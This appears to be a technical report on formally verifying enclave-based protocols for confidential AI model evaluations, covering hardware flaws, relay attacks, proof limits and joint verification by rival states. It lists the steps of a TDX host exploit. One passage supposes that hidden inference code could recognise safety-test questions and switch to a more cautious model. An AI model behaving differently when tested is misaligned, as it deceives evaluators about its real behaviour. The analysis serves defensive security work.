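Symbolic and computational proofs assume that nonces, ephemeral keys and Diffie-Hellman secrets are unpredictable. In practice, software in an enclave may get some of its randomness from RDSEED, a processor instruction that returns a number and sets a flag to report success. In October 2025, AMD disclosed that the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of RDSEED on its Zen 5 processors could return 0 too often while still reporting success (CVE-2025-62626). A sound 32-bit generator returns 0 about once in 4.3 billion calls. If a program assembles a 256-bit seed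 from eight 32-bit calls and six of them wrongly return 0, only 64 unknown bits remain, few enough for a well-funded attacker to search.

Most systems mix several sources of randomness, which would limit the damage, and the 64-bit form of the instruction was not affected. But Sardar and colleagues describe a plausible way the flaw could affect TLS keys, because the widely used OpenSSL library has a build option that seeds its random number generator from the processor's instructions. An enclave with a predictable key would still produce valid evidence.

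AMD suggested using the 64-bit form of the instruction, treating a result of 0 as a failure and retrying, or hiding the instruction from software. One way to hide it is through a setting in the host's virtualization software, but that doesn't help parties who distrust the host. Those parties should put a workaround in the approved code or require firmware with AMD's fix, which reached the main server chips in late 2025.

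### Firmware that let the host turn on debugging

The ProVerif proof about TDX assumes that the TDX module isolates guests correctly. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google engineers tested that assumption by reading the module's code. Over nine months, they considered 81 potential attack vectors and confirmed 10 security issues. The most serious was in a signed program that sets up TDX. The program mishandled interrupts when leaving its privileged mode, so untrusted code could run in that mode and compromise every guest. Intel fixed the issues before the production release.

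Version 1.5 of the module added nearly 35,000 lines of code, largely for live migration and for running virtual machines inside a guest. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, found five vulnerabilities in it. Four could leak the module's own memory. The fifth, CVE-2025-30513, gave the host full access to any guest that was allowed to migrate:

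1. The guest passes attestation with debugging off, and its owner sends it secrets.
2. The host starts importing the guest's settings on the destination machine and sends the processor a flood of interrupts, which makes the import pause.
3. During the pause, the host calls the command for setting up a new guest, with debugging on and a deliberately invalid value in another field.
4. The module turns on debugging, notices the invalid value and rejects the command, but does not undo the change.
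5. The host resumes the import, which does not check the settings again.
6. The module now treats the guest as open to debugging, so the host can read the migration key and decrypt the guest's memory.

One machine can be both the source and the destination of a migration. A host could therefore start migrating a guest to itself, never finish, and read the guest's memory throughout an evaluation.

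The debugging setting in the evidence was accurate when the hardware signed it, so the integrity and freshness properties that Sardar and colleagues proved for TDX do not rule out this attack. A model of the module's commands, like the Tamarin model of AMD's firmware, might have missed it too. The attack needs an import that pauses halfway and a rejected command that leaves a change behind. Tamarin applies each rule completely or not at all, so a model with one rule per command cannot represent either. The analyst would have to divide the import into steps and model failed commands.

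Intel fixed the flaw by adding a state that blocks the set-up command once an import has started. Customers received updated modules between September and December 2025, and Google found no sign that anyone had used the vulnerabilities against its customers. Swidowski and colleagues advise customers to check that migration is off until the fix is fully deployed.

Neither Google review covered the SGX enclave that signs TDX evidence or the source code of MCHECK, Intel's closed-source program for checking the platform's configuration. Unlike the first team, the second had a machine to test attacks on. It also used Google's Gemini models to help look for bugs, while conventional static analysis found little.

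### An audit that missed a relay attack

Formal analysis can also find what a conventional review misses. Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users apply AI to their messages without letting Meta read them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes the system as built from AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, which are much like the hardware an AI evaluation would need.

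*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists 28 findings from a review that took 12 weeks of effort. Eight were high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. One high-severity finding was that remote attestation lacked freshness guarantees. Others concerned encryption key changes that could reveal users' identities, and sensitive data that the app could log on a user's device. The full report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), also includes a threat model and a review of Meta's fixes. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a second assessment of the message-summary service, which took 115 person-days.

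In January 2026, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet presented ProVerif results on relay attacks, which applied to Meta's design. Miladinovic and colleagues note that Trail of Bits had neither found the attack nor used formal methods.

The relay attack is easy to miss when reading code because every signature and comparison can be correct, but ProVerif searched for it directly. The researchers' model contained no app logs or user identities, however, so it could not have found those problems. The auditors had also found a serious weakness in the same part of the system. One missed attack is a good reason to add a formal model to an audit, but not to replace the audit with one.

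Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the relay finding. It revised *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) in March 2026. By September, Sardar and colleagues listed the updated specification with a different binder but still considered the system vulnerable.

### What a symbolic proof guarantees

When ProVerif or Tamarin proves a property, no attacker that follows the model's rules can violate it, however many sessions it opens and however it combines their messages. Testing cannot show this, because testers can try only some of the possible runs. The proof holds only within the model's limits, such as the limit of two migrations per guest in the SEV-SNP analysis, and only if the tool is correct.

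The parties need other kinds of evidence for everything outside the model:

| What the proof leaves open | How an evaluation could fail | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cryptography | An attacker forges a signature made with a weak algorithm | Computational proof |
| Correct code | The client accepts evidence without comparing the nonce | Proofs about the code, tests and audits |
| No side channels | Timing shows which answers were right | Noninterference proof that includes time, and measurements on the hardware |
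| The right properties | The formula does not mention the machine, so a diversion satisfies it | Review by both parties, and trials on protocols with known flaws |
| A faithful model | The vendor's documents omit a component that can forge evidence | Formal specifications from vendors, and experiments on real machines |
| A program that measures the right thing | The grader counts any answer containing "I can't help" as safe | Reading the code, and trial runs on models with known behaviour |

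A model can include stolen keys through reveal rules, but it cannot show how hard it would be to steal them by physical attack.

Security analysis cannot catch the failure in the last row. Suppose a model writes "I can't help with that, but here is how others do it" and then gives full instructions. The faulty grader would count the answer as safe, and the enclave would sign the score. Both parties would have strong evidence that the approved program produced the score.

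### Linking models to code

One way to keep a model consistent with its implementation is to generate one from the other. The ProVerif model behind the relay findings builds on a 2017 model of draft TLS 1.3 by Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi. They wrote the core of a working TLS implementation in a restricted form of JavaScript and automatically extracted a ProVerif model from it. Other tools generate code from a model.

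Either method makes a programmer less likely to leave out a check that the model contains. The translator becomes part of the trusted computing base unless somebody proves it correct, and people still write the cryptographic library and the certificate parser by hand. Generated code also reproduces any flaw in the design. A client generated from a model of Cocos AI's old protocol would have compared the report data correctly but remained open to the leaked-key relay.

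Testing an existing implementation against the model requires less change. Suppose the model's client checks the hardware's signature, the certificate chain, the measurement, the nonce and the public key. Testers can make each item wrong, empty or missing, which gives 15 tests. Replaying complete evidence from another session adds one more, and the total doubles to 32 if the client accepts both AMD and Intel hardware. Miladinovic and colleagues had planned tests of this kind, such as malformed nonces, expired reports and altered certificate extensions. To catch the AMD flaw, they would also have needed a test with the report data missing.

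Analysts can also use the model to design harder tests. If they delete one check and rerun Tamarin, it may find an attack that the check had prevented. Testers can then try the same sequence of messages on the real client, which should reject it.

These methods would have helped with some of the failures above more than others:

| Failure | Code generated from a model | Tests based on a model |
|---|---|---|
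| Missing report data in Cocos AI | Would probably have prevented it | Would have found it if a test left the field out |
| Image substitution in Contrast | Only if the model included the container policy | Only if the tests tried substituted images |
| Faulty RDSEED instruction | No help | No help without statistical tests of the random numbers |
| Debugging flaw in TDX | Only if the model included interrupted and failed commands | Only if the tests interrupted an import |

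The client that checks the evidence is the best place to start, because it is small and the parties control it. The developer and the evaluator could each write their own client from the same formal model and exchange test cases. A mistake in the developer's client could still expose the weights, but the evaluator's client would not necessarily have the same mistake.

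## Specifying and verifying a complete evaluation protocol

Someone has to specify the whole evaluation, from the first exchange of random numbers to the erasure of the weights, before the developer and the evaluator can each write a client from a shared formal model. Several teams have built working prototypes, but nobody appears to have published a machine-checked model of a complete evaluation protocol.

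### Prototypes and their cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, inside Amazon's enclaves on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. These enclaves had no access to a GPU, so the model ran on ordinary processor cores, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on a general-knowledge test |
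|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, no enclave, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the price of the four cores without an enclave. Adding the enclave slightly more than doubled that price, mainly because it needed a larger machine.

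Confidential GPUs have since removed most of this overhead. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7% for a Llama model of the same size and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that, after tuning, confidential inference on newer GPUs performed almost as well as ordinary inference.

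The main successor is the Google pilot, which *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August. Trask and colleagues give its overhead as less than 5%, but take that figure from a 2023 source. They also tested the same Gemini model on private prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's institute used GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, so it did not test the protection of valuable secrets.

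### Errors that a formal model would expose

Schnabl and colleagues argue for the security of their protocol in prose. Their printed pseudocode contains three errors:

- The final evidence covers hashes of the model, audit code and test data, but not the score, which the enclave publishes separately. A host could change the score on its way to the public log.
- When the enclave returns a compressed model to the developer, it encrypts the model under a value that has already crossed the network. Anyone who recorded that value could decrypt the model.
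- The enclave tries to open the evaluator's files with the developer's key, so an honest run could never finish.

The surrounding text describes the first two steps correctly, so these are probably notation errors. ProVerif or Tamarin would have reported them as a failure of agreement, a failure of secrecy and the absence of any complete run.

Existing models cover parts of the problem. *LIRA-V* (2021) describes a protocol in which two small devices attest to each other, and the protocol verifier Scyther found no attacks on it. The properties checked include non-injective agreement, which the paper counts as protection against replay, although it still allows a device to accept the same run twice. The Tamarin analysis of cloud functions is closer to an evaluation but does not include two parties that keep secrets from each other.

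### A complete run, message by message

The construction below combines defences from the designs discussed so far. It is an illustration, and nobody has verified it.

The developer D and the evaluator E first agree on the code, the release rule q and the machine c. Each builds the code from source and confirms that the measurement is m. Trask and colleagues recommend such reproducible builds because a measurement alone shows that the software is fixed but does not identify it. The measured configuration includes both parties' public signing keys, so the enclave T can recognise their signatures.

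```
1.  D → E      sign(D, <nD, hD>)             hD = hash(w, sD)
    E → D      sign(E, <nE, hE>)             hE = hash(t, sE)
               r = <nD, nE>,   d = <m, q, hD, hE>
2.  T          creates a key pair with public half k
3.  T → D      sign(ak, <c, m, hash("connection", r, k, bD)>)
    T → E      sign(ak, <c, m, hash("connection", r, k, bE)>)
4.  D → E      sign(D, <r, d, c, k>)
    E → D      sign(E, <r, d, c, k>)
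5.  D → T      w, sD and both signatures from step 4
    E → T      t, sE and both signatures from step 4
6.  T          checks the signatures and commitments, then
               computes v = out(m, q, w, t) with seed hash(sD, sE)
7.  T → D, E   v, x, sign(ak, <c, m, hash("result", r, d, v, x)>)
8.  T          erases the inputs and keys, and shuts down
```

The numbers nD and nE are nonces, and sD and sE are secret random numbers that hide the committed inputs. The binders bD and bE come from the two parties' separate TLS connections to the enclave. The labels "connection" and "result" stop anyone from passing off one kind of evidence as the other. Both parties receive the score here, but under a different release rule, step 7 would send each party only its own share of the output.

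| Step | Goal | Flaw if omitted | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nonces and commitments | Freshness, fixed inputs | The developer adjusts the model after learning the questions | Correspondence proof in ProVerif or Tamarin |
| 2. New key | Damage from a leaked key stays within one run | A thief with an old key intercepts a later model | Proof about the code, with a reveal rule in the protocol model |
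| 3. Evidence on each connection | Inputs reach the approved enclave on the agreed machine | Relay or diversion | Symbolic model of attested TLS |
| 4. Signed terms | Both parties mean the same run | The host feeds its own questions to the model | Symbolic model with many copies of the enclave |
| 5. Delivery | Secrecy in transit | The host reads the inputs | Computational proof for the channel |
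| 6. Checks and test | The score comes from the agreed inputs | A party substitutes another input | Proof about the code, and trial runs of the grader |
| 7. Signed result | Agreement on the score, secrecy up to q | The host changes the score | Correspondence and equivalence proofs, and noninterference for the output gate |
| 8. Erasure | Secrecy after the run | A later break-in exposes the weights | Proof about the code, and tests of the hardware |

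The random number x in step 7 prevents the host from learning the score. On Intel's TDX, the host carries the enclave's report to the quoting enclave and can read the hash inside it. The host can also read r and d from the messages between the parties. Without x, it could hash each of the 101 possible percentage scores with r and d and see which result matches.

Step 8 may not happen if the host cuts the power first. The processor destroys the key to the enclave's memory when the enclave stops, so the weights there should remain unreadable. The GPU has to clear its own memory, and the parties would need separate evidence that it does.

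### Either party may be the attacker

To represent a dishonest party, the analyst can add a reveal rule that gives the attacker that party's signing key. The analyst then checks three cases: both parties honest, only the developer honest, and only the evaluator honest.

A change that helps one party can hurt the other. Suppose the evaluator wants the enclave to publish sD so that customers can later confirm that a service runs the tested model. Anyone with a suspected copy of the weights could then check whether it is genuine, which the developer may not want.

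Correspondence properties do not detect this kind of leak. To test for it with an equivalence, an analyst could declare two models that always get the same score:

```
out(m, q, w1, t) = out(m, q, w2, t)      for every t
```

ProVerif can then check whether a dishonest evaluator can tell which of the two models the developer used. A protocol that published a plain hash of the weights would fail this check. The check covers only pairs of models that agree on every test, but the secrecy goal also covers pairs that agree only on the test being run. Proofs about the program must cover those remaining pairs.

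### One enclave and two connections

*πRA* (Lanckriet, Busi and Devriese) shows that attestation does not distinguish between copies of an enclave. It extends the applied pi calculus, the notation ProVerif is based on, with an operation that gives a program a token tied to the hash of its own code. Other programs can require this token before communicating with it.

They used the calculus to analyse MAGE, a scheme that lets several enclaves authenticate one another, and found a limitation that the original MAGE paper had not mentioned. Suppose an enclave sends 5 once and then 6 every time after. A client that asks twice expects two different numbers. But a host that runs two copies of the enclave can give the client 5 both times, each time with a valid attestation.

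A single client can prevent this by setting up a session with one copy. Several clients may each have a session with a different copy, so they have to coordinate. Lanckriet and colleagues suggest a group key exchange or a table of the enclaves' public keys. In step 4, the two parties coordinate in a simple way by both signing the enclave's key k before either sends a secret.

The host might still duplicate an enclave after the enclave has created k, which gives both copies the same key. The developer could then send its weights to one copy while the evaluator sends its questions to the other. The run would stall because each copy needs both parties' committed inputs, but the host could not substitute its own questions.

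### A host that restores old states

A Tamarin model includes rollback only if the analyst adds it. Two rules are enough for complete snapshots:

```
rule Host_save:     [ Enclave(state) ]  -->  [ Enclave(state), !Saved(state) ]
rule Host_restore:  [ !Saved(state) ]   -->  [ Enclave(state) ]
```

The second rule does not require the current enclave to have stopped, so it also represents copies that run side by side.

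With these rules, the earlier goal of at most one computation per label is false, because the host can save the enclave just before the test and run the test again. The goal has to become weaker:

```
Ran(c, r, d, v)  ∧  Ran(c', r, d', v')   ⇒   c = c'  ∧  d = d'  ∧  v = v'
```

The host may repeat the computation but must always get the same score. The signed terms and commitments fix the machine and the inputs. The seed, which neither party can predict when making its commitment, fixes the model's random choices. This works only if the software is deterministic. On a GPU, the order in which threads finish can slightly change a sum, so the parties would need software that always adds in the same order.

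This approach needs no counter inside the enclave. Each new label needs a fresh signature from both parties, so they can count the runs in their own records.

A malicious host could still repeat the same test a hundred times, measure timing or power use, and average out the noise. The two rules also cover only snapshots of the whole enclave. An attacker with an interposer might restore only one block of memory, which could alter the computation in ways the model does not represent.

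### Programs that arrive during the run

In the Google pilot, the parties uploaded code as well as data, and either could hide parts of its code from the other. Trask and colleagues limit hidden code to approved functions, such as ordinary tensor arithmetic, that cannot send data out of the enclave.

This restriction protects secrecy better than it protects the score. Hidden inference code could use only approved arithmetic and still recognise questions that look like a safety test, then switch to a more cautious model. An analyst could represent hidden code as a function the attacker chooses, whose output goes only to the next approved step. The analyst could then prove that the enclave ran the agreed function, but not that customers receive the same one.

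πRA, the calculus of Lanckriet and colleagues, represents code more directly than the Tamarin model of AMD's firmware, which uses fixed labels. In πRA, a program's hash is a hash of its text, and the same text determines its behaviour. In one example, a small evaluation, a prover sends a secret to an attested program, which checks the secret, sends "true" or "false" to a second party and discards the secret. The second party learns only the answer, regardless of who runs the machine.

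πRA comes with written proofs rather than an automated verifier. Its communication operations also prevent replay and man-in-the-middle attacks by definition. A proof in πRA would therefore apply to a real evaluation only if its attested TLS connections provided the same protection.

### From protocol rules to requirements for code

Guttman and Ramsdell offer a way to state what a protocol requires of its environment. Their tool, CPSA, starts from a partial description of an execution, such as "the client has completed its run", and works out what else must have happened. The analyst supplies hardware rules that describe the processor, trust rules that describe what organisations do, and attestation rules that describe how known code behaves.

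Their main example resembles a single test question. A client encrypts a yes-or-no question and two random values under the enclave's key. The enclave returns the first value for "yes" and the second for "no", so an eavesdropper who knows the question still cannot tell what the answer was. The attestation rule, in simplified form, is:

```
Enclave(c, m, k)  ∧  ApprovedCode(m)   ⇒   only that code uses k's private half,

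and only as the protocol prescribes
```

Without this rule, CPSA can no longer show that the enclave answered, because an attacker with the private key might have returned either value. CPSA can show nothing about the other end if the analyst deletes the rule that makes the client check attestation before asking. Each run took at most a few seconds on a laptop, so analysts can test many variations.

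For an evaluation, the attestation rule would be that code with measurement m carries out the enclave's part of steps 2 to 8 and uses its keys only to do so. This is an assumption in the protocol model, and the people verifying the code have to prove it.

### Why separate proofs may not add up

A proof of the eight steps could assume a secure channel, an honest platform and a correct program, and leave other teams to prove each assumption. The combined claim holds only if those teams prove properties at least as strong as the ones assumed.

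Two proofs can use the same word for different things. A machine's identity is a long-term key in a security chip in Sardar's model of attested TLS, but an identifier in the processor in AMD's evidence. Both proofs could be correct even if the key and the processor were in different buildings. To join the proofs, the parties need a certificate that covers both identifiers, and they have to prevent anyone from later separating the chip from the processor.

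Proofs can also cover different periods. A platform proof may show that evidence was accurate when the hardware signed it, but the protocol relies on it remaining accurate until step 8. Migration, firmware updates and the TDX debugging flaw can all make the evidence inaccurate between signing and that step.

*PRA-TLS* has a gap of this kind. It is designed for SGX-style enclaves, which rely on an ordinary program on the same machine to call them. The paper calls this local program the client application, so the protocol does not attest a remote party such as the developer. It works as follows:

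1. A trusted background program hashes the application's code together with the verifier's nonce.
2. A security chip signs measurements of the software that the machine loaded.
3. A second enclave encrypts the nonce with a key that only enclaves on that machine can derive, so the first enclave can reject evidence relayed from elsewhere.

Tamarin verified every property, but the model replaces TLS with a secure channel and leaves out the attestation of the enclave itself, relying on earlier studies. In one of them, from 2024, Sardar and colleagues found that attackers could replay evidence in RA-TLS, which PRA-TLS extends. PRA-TLS may avoid this flaw because it creates a new certificate with the verifier's nonce for every connection, but the Tamarin proof does not establish this.

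PRA-TLS also requires trusting the machine's Linux kernel, which would be unwise if a rival hosted the machine. An evaluation in a confidential virtual machine has less need for PRA-TLS because the calling program is already inside the enclave.

Some proofs are designed to fit together. Copland is a language for specifying attestation across several layers of a system. In *An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols*, Petz and Alexander (2020) used Coq to verify Copland's compiler and virtual machine against the language's definition. The virtual machine therefore carries out the same protocol that an analyst studies in Copland, provided the software underneath works.

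### How much work a full proof would take

A single complete model would combine TLS, the processor's attestation, the GPU's sessions and the eight steps. Current tools probably could not finish verifying it, because the extended TLS model took a month to run and SPDM alone required a lot of memory. Reusing other people's models can also be slow. Sardar reports that the main parts of the TLS model the team first tried to extend had no comments.

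Other teams avoided the problem by simplifying TLS. Guttman and Ramsdell replaced it with a single public-key encryption, arguing that any version of TLS that ensures integrity would lead to the same conclusions. This simplification is reasonable for their question, but it would hide the relay attacks that depend on how the evidence is bound to the connection.

A practical project could start by modeling the eight steps over an ideal channel, including the rollback rules and the three cases of dishonesty. This model would be much smaller than the model of AMD's firmware. The team could then replace the ideal channel with a post-handshake attestation design and prove that it has the ideal channel's stated properties. AI systems could write much of the model and many of the lemmas, but both parties would still need to read the assumptions that connect one proof to another.

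The analyst can also use the table of omitted steps to test the finished model. When the analyst deletes a step, the tool should find the flaw listed beside it, if a symbolic model can represent that flaw. If the tool finds nothing, either the step is unnecessary or the model leaves out something the attacker can do.

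## Specifications written and checked jointly by rival states

Rival states, unlike companies, usually cannot take a dispute over an evaluation to court, and each may suspect the other of writing the specification to its own advantage. No two rival states appear to have jointly verified an evaluation protocol. The nearest precedents come from Swiss election law, nuclear arms control and internet standards, and each covers only part of the problem.

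### Proofs that either side can recheck

A state can verify a rival's machine-checked proof that a protocol is secure by rerunning the check on its own computers, whoever wrote the proof. If the rival's experts only audit the protocol and declare it secure, the state has to trust them. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent computer checks.

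How much the states must still trust the software depends on the tool. Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq produce a complete proof, and a small core program checks every step. A suspicious state could write its own checker. ProVerif reports that no attack exists in the model, but it doesn't normally produce a proof that other software can check. A state that distrusts ProVerif would have to repeat the analysis in another tool, such as Tamarin.

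### What Swiss examiners found

Switzerland requires both a symbolic and a cryptographic proof for electronic voting systems. The *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting* also requires independent experts to examine the protocol, the software, the infrastructure and its resistance to intruders. Swiss Post, which supplies the current system, publishes its ProVerif models. According to its *FAQ Answers to frequently asked questions and definition of terms*, suitable software can check these models automatically.

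In *Review of Symbolic Proofs for Swiss Post's Voting System*, Basin (2021) ran every model and confirmed all the claimed theorems, but stressed that a reviewer's main task is to judge whether the models are appropriate. The verifiability models had groups of two control components, the servers that check one another, where the law required groups of four. The models omitted login, and participants stopped when a check failed. The privacy and verifiability models also used different names for keys, which made it much harder to compare them with the design.

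Radomirović, Boureanu and Schneider (2025), in *Review of the Symbolic Models V1.4 of the Swiss Post Voting System*, reran a later version of the models, and ProVerif again returned all the expected results. Yet they reported that, in the models, a function meant to reject ballots with invalid cryptographic proofs accepted every ballot, as it had in the 2024 models. They also confirmed that Swiss Post had repaired a privacy model in which an impossible condition had stopped a component from recording confirmed votes.

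A model that accepts every ballot gives the attacker extra options, so a verifiability property proved in it probably still holds for the real system. A model component that never records votes is more dangerous, because the real system can do things the model cannot, and the proof does not cover them. Rerunning ProVerif reveals neither fault, since its results are correct for the model it is given.

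Examiners also kept finding flaws in the voting system itself. *Final Report on Releases 1.4.0 to 1.4.3* (Haines, 2024) described newly found problems that violated the system's privacy and integrity goals. One came from a recent change, and another had existed for several years. Haines also found that the software was maturing while the specification and proofs lagged behind.

Rival states could copy the publication of models and the outside examination. They could not copy the role of the Swiss Federal Chancellery, which sets the rules and commissions the examiners, because neither state would accept the other in that position. The Chancellery's official explanation of the rules requires operators to split the vote-decryption key among four control components, at least one of which the canton must run. Votes must stay secret even if only one of the four is honest. Rival states could divide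 control of an evaluation in a similar way, with each running a component whose approval the enclave needs before it releases a score. All four Swiss components may currently run the same software, so one bug could affect them all. The Chancellery wants individual components to use software from independent makers in the future.

### Definitions and assumptions

Suppose both states accept a proof that a score belongs to the model the developer committed to. The developer's state takes "the model" to mean only the weights, while the evaluator's state thinks it also includes the filters that block dangerous answers in the public product. The commitment covers only the weights, so the proof is correct, but the evaluator's state has misunderstood what the score measures.

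A proof can also be fair in form and one-sided in practice. In simplified form, a property with exceptions for stolen keys might be:

```
Accept(P, r, c, d, v)
  ⇒  Ran(c, r, d, v)
     ∨ Revealed(attestation key of machine c)
     ∨ Revealed(manufacturer's root key)
```

Both states can recheck this property and agree that it holds. But if one state could force the manufacturer to hand over the root key, the last exception costs that state little and may cover the very attack that the other state fears most. For each assumption, the parties should therefore ask who could most easily break it:

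| Assumption | Who could most easily break it | What the other state could request |
|---|---|---|
| The root key is secret | The manufacturer's home state | A matching score from a chip made elsewhere |
| Nobody tampers with the machine | The state that hosts it | Joint guards, or a site in a third country |
| The firmware follows its specification | The manufacturer | Source code, and a way to confirm that the chip runs it |
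| The compiler translates the code faithfully | Whoever supplied the compiler | A compiler that both states have built from source |

The hardware is the hardest part to settle. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, and a Chinese team could recheck every proof about their products and still not know whether the chips it received match the model used in the proofs. Buying machines at random from ordinary stock would make it harder to supply an altered batch to one customer, but it would not help against a weakness in every chip or a copied root key. An American team would have the same problem with a Chinese processor, such as the Hygon chip used to test TLSLatch.

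### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Arms control researchers have worked on a similar hardware problem. An inspector wants to know whether a sealed container holds the declared nuclear material, but the full measurement could reveal secrets of the warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only whether the measurement meets them. It resembles the output gate described earlier, which releases only a score.

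Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007. Their 2010 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative*, describes two prototypes, one built in each country from the joint design. A gamma-ray detector sent data to an electronic unit made of ordinary commercial parts, which showed a green or red light and then deleted its data. Before use, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and take the removed one away to examine. After use, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

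In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector, with radioactive cobalt in place of a weapon's core. The host supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and the inspectors did not authenticate it during the exercise. The exercise therefore left open how an inspector could trust equipment the host had handled.

A later version checked for weapons-grade plutonium by testing whether the ratio of two isotopes exceeded a threshold, without revealing the ratio. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) explains that the team wrote the software twice, once in the high-level language Ada and once in assembly code, to learn which was easier to authenticate. Assembly code is closer to what the processor runs, so an inspector has less translation to check. The British and Norwegian governments still described the device as a research tool, and found that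 authenticating equipment and then keeping it under control was elaborate and slow.

Two states could adapt module swapping for an evaluation. The host would provide several identical servers, and the other state would choose one for the run and take others apart. But this gives weaker assurance for a processor with billions of transistors than for a simple electronic unit, because the inspecting state would learn little from one chip about small changes to another. It also could not freely examine the server used for the run, since that server might still contain secrets.

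Britain and Norway are also allies, so a closer political precedent is the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on ways to verify classified forms of material from nuclear weapons. The British and Norwegian governments distinguish trust in another state from confidence in one's own ability to detect cheating, and rivals need only the second.

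### Formal analysis in internet standards

Engineers from rival countries already analyse attestation protocols together at the IETF. The charter of its Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) group commits the group to working with researchers on formal analysis "in parallel with the specification work".

The TLS group has a more detailed process. It grew out of *Proposal* (Connolly, 2024), which suggested that a panel decide how much analysis each new draft needs. According to the IETF slides *TLS FATT*, the group consults the panel after adopting a draft. The panel may conclude that the draft needs no further analysis, that someone can update an existing written proof, or that someone should build a model in a particular tool. If the draft needed analysis, the panel judges whether the work is sufficient before the group finishes the draft. The panel deliberates in private, but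 the group as a whole makes the decision.

The process has had problems that would probably be worse between rival states. *Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (Sardar, 2026) notes that few people can do the analysis, and that authors want the group to accept a draft while analysts look for cases where it fails. A draft's authors may contact the panel directly, but other members of the group have to go through the chairs, who once shortened "Tamarin-like" to "Tamarin". Sardar wants each draft to state its motivation, threat model and security goals, and to include a diagram showing what each participant knows at the start. Any ambiguity in the threat model, goals or diagram would count as an attack.

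Sardar and colleagues, whose work on relay attacks fed the dispute within the SEAT group, include researchers in Germany, China, the Netherlands and Canada, and one at CoreWeave, an American cloud company. Songbo Bu, who works for a company in Shanghai, co-discovered the two critical flaws in Cocos AI's client. The IETF met in Shenzhen in March 2026 and in Vienna in July. The ProVerif models have an open licence, so anyone can rerun or change them. However, people take part in the IETF as individuals, and their governments have not promised to accept the results.

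### A joint procedure

Two states could combine these practices in five steps:

1. **Agree on the goals.** Before anyone builds a model, the states write each goal in both languages and as a formula. They add one example run that satisfies the goal and one that violates it. Officials who cannot read the formula can then still notice that it permits a run they want to forbid.
2. **Build two models.** Each state's team works alone from the same specification, preferably in a different tool. Both use the specification's names for keys and events, as Basin recommends. Each team sends the other a hash of its finished model before either reveals its work, so neither can copy.
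3. **Exchange models and attacks.** Each team reruns the other's proofs, reads its assumptions and tries every attack against its own model.
4. **Build the software separately.** Each state compiles the agreed source code on its own machines and confirms that it gets the same measurement. Each also writes its own client.
5. **Agree on revisions.** A new version takes effect only after both states sign it. They decide beforehand which changes need a new model, which need only an updated proof, and who may suspend evaluations when a flaw appears.

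The two models are most useful when they disagree:

| First team's result | Second team's result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Same attack | The protocol has a flaw |
| Attack | Proof | The specification is ambiguous, or one model is wrong |
| Proof | Proof | The property holds under the assumptions that both models share |

The two states' analyses can agree and still miss the same flaw. If neither model includes timing, for example, a second proof adds no evidence about timing leaks.

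A state that finds an attack may keep it secret for later use. The other state's main protection is its own analysis, which might find the same attack. Each team could also test the other with deliberately flawed versions of the protocol. A team that fails to report a planted flaw either has a weak model or is withholding results. But a hostile team could report the planted flaws and conceal a real one, so the test mainly measures competence.

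The states also need a deadline for fixing flaws before publishing them. For the relay attacks, almost six months passed between the first report to a vendor and the public vulnerability record. Sardar and colleagues released the formal models but not working attack code. Rival states could suspend evaluations during such a period, because both would know about the flaw and either could exploit it.

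### Objections about speed and secrecy

A critic could reasonably argue that the AI model would be out of date before the states had finished writing and checking the specification. Cremers and colleagues needed six to seven person-months for four partial models of SPDM. In Switzerland, examiners recommended a set of improvements to the symbolic proofs in 2022, and it was still pending in December 2025. The British and Norwegian device was still a research tool after eight years.

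The states could verify one protocol and use it to evaluate many AI models, because the weights and questions are inputs. AI systems could also speed up the modelling, though probably not the negotiations over goals and inspections. Some hardware and firmware changes made in the meantime will require new analysis. If an evaluation is urgent, the states could use a partly verified protocol with questions whose leak would do the evaluator little harm. The developer would find this compromise harder to accept, because it cannot replace leaked weights.

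The second objection is that joint work reveals too much. A rival can learn from a threat model which attacks a state considers realistic, and a detailed plan of the machine room may help an intruder. The states can avoid much of this exposure by rehearsing with a published model, public questions and ordinary hardware. Britain and Norway did something similar with their cobalt source and an invented weapons laboratory, and they swapped roles so that each could see the problem from the other's position.

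Withholding information can also make an inspection less effective. In a 2010 exercise, the British hosts did not give the Norwegian inspectors plans of a storage building or details of the containers. The hosts also described the building ambiguously, and the two sides misunderstood each other about its purpose. The inspectors could not identify routes by which someone might remove material, or judge whether the seals would work. An evaluator that is not allowed to see how a server connects to the rest of a data centre would have similar trouble ruling out a hidden route for its questions.

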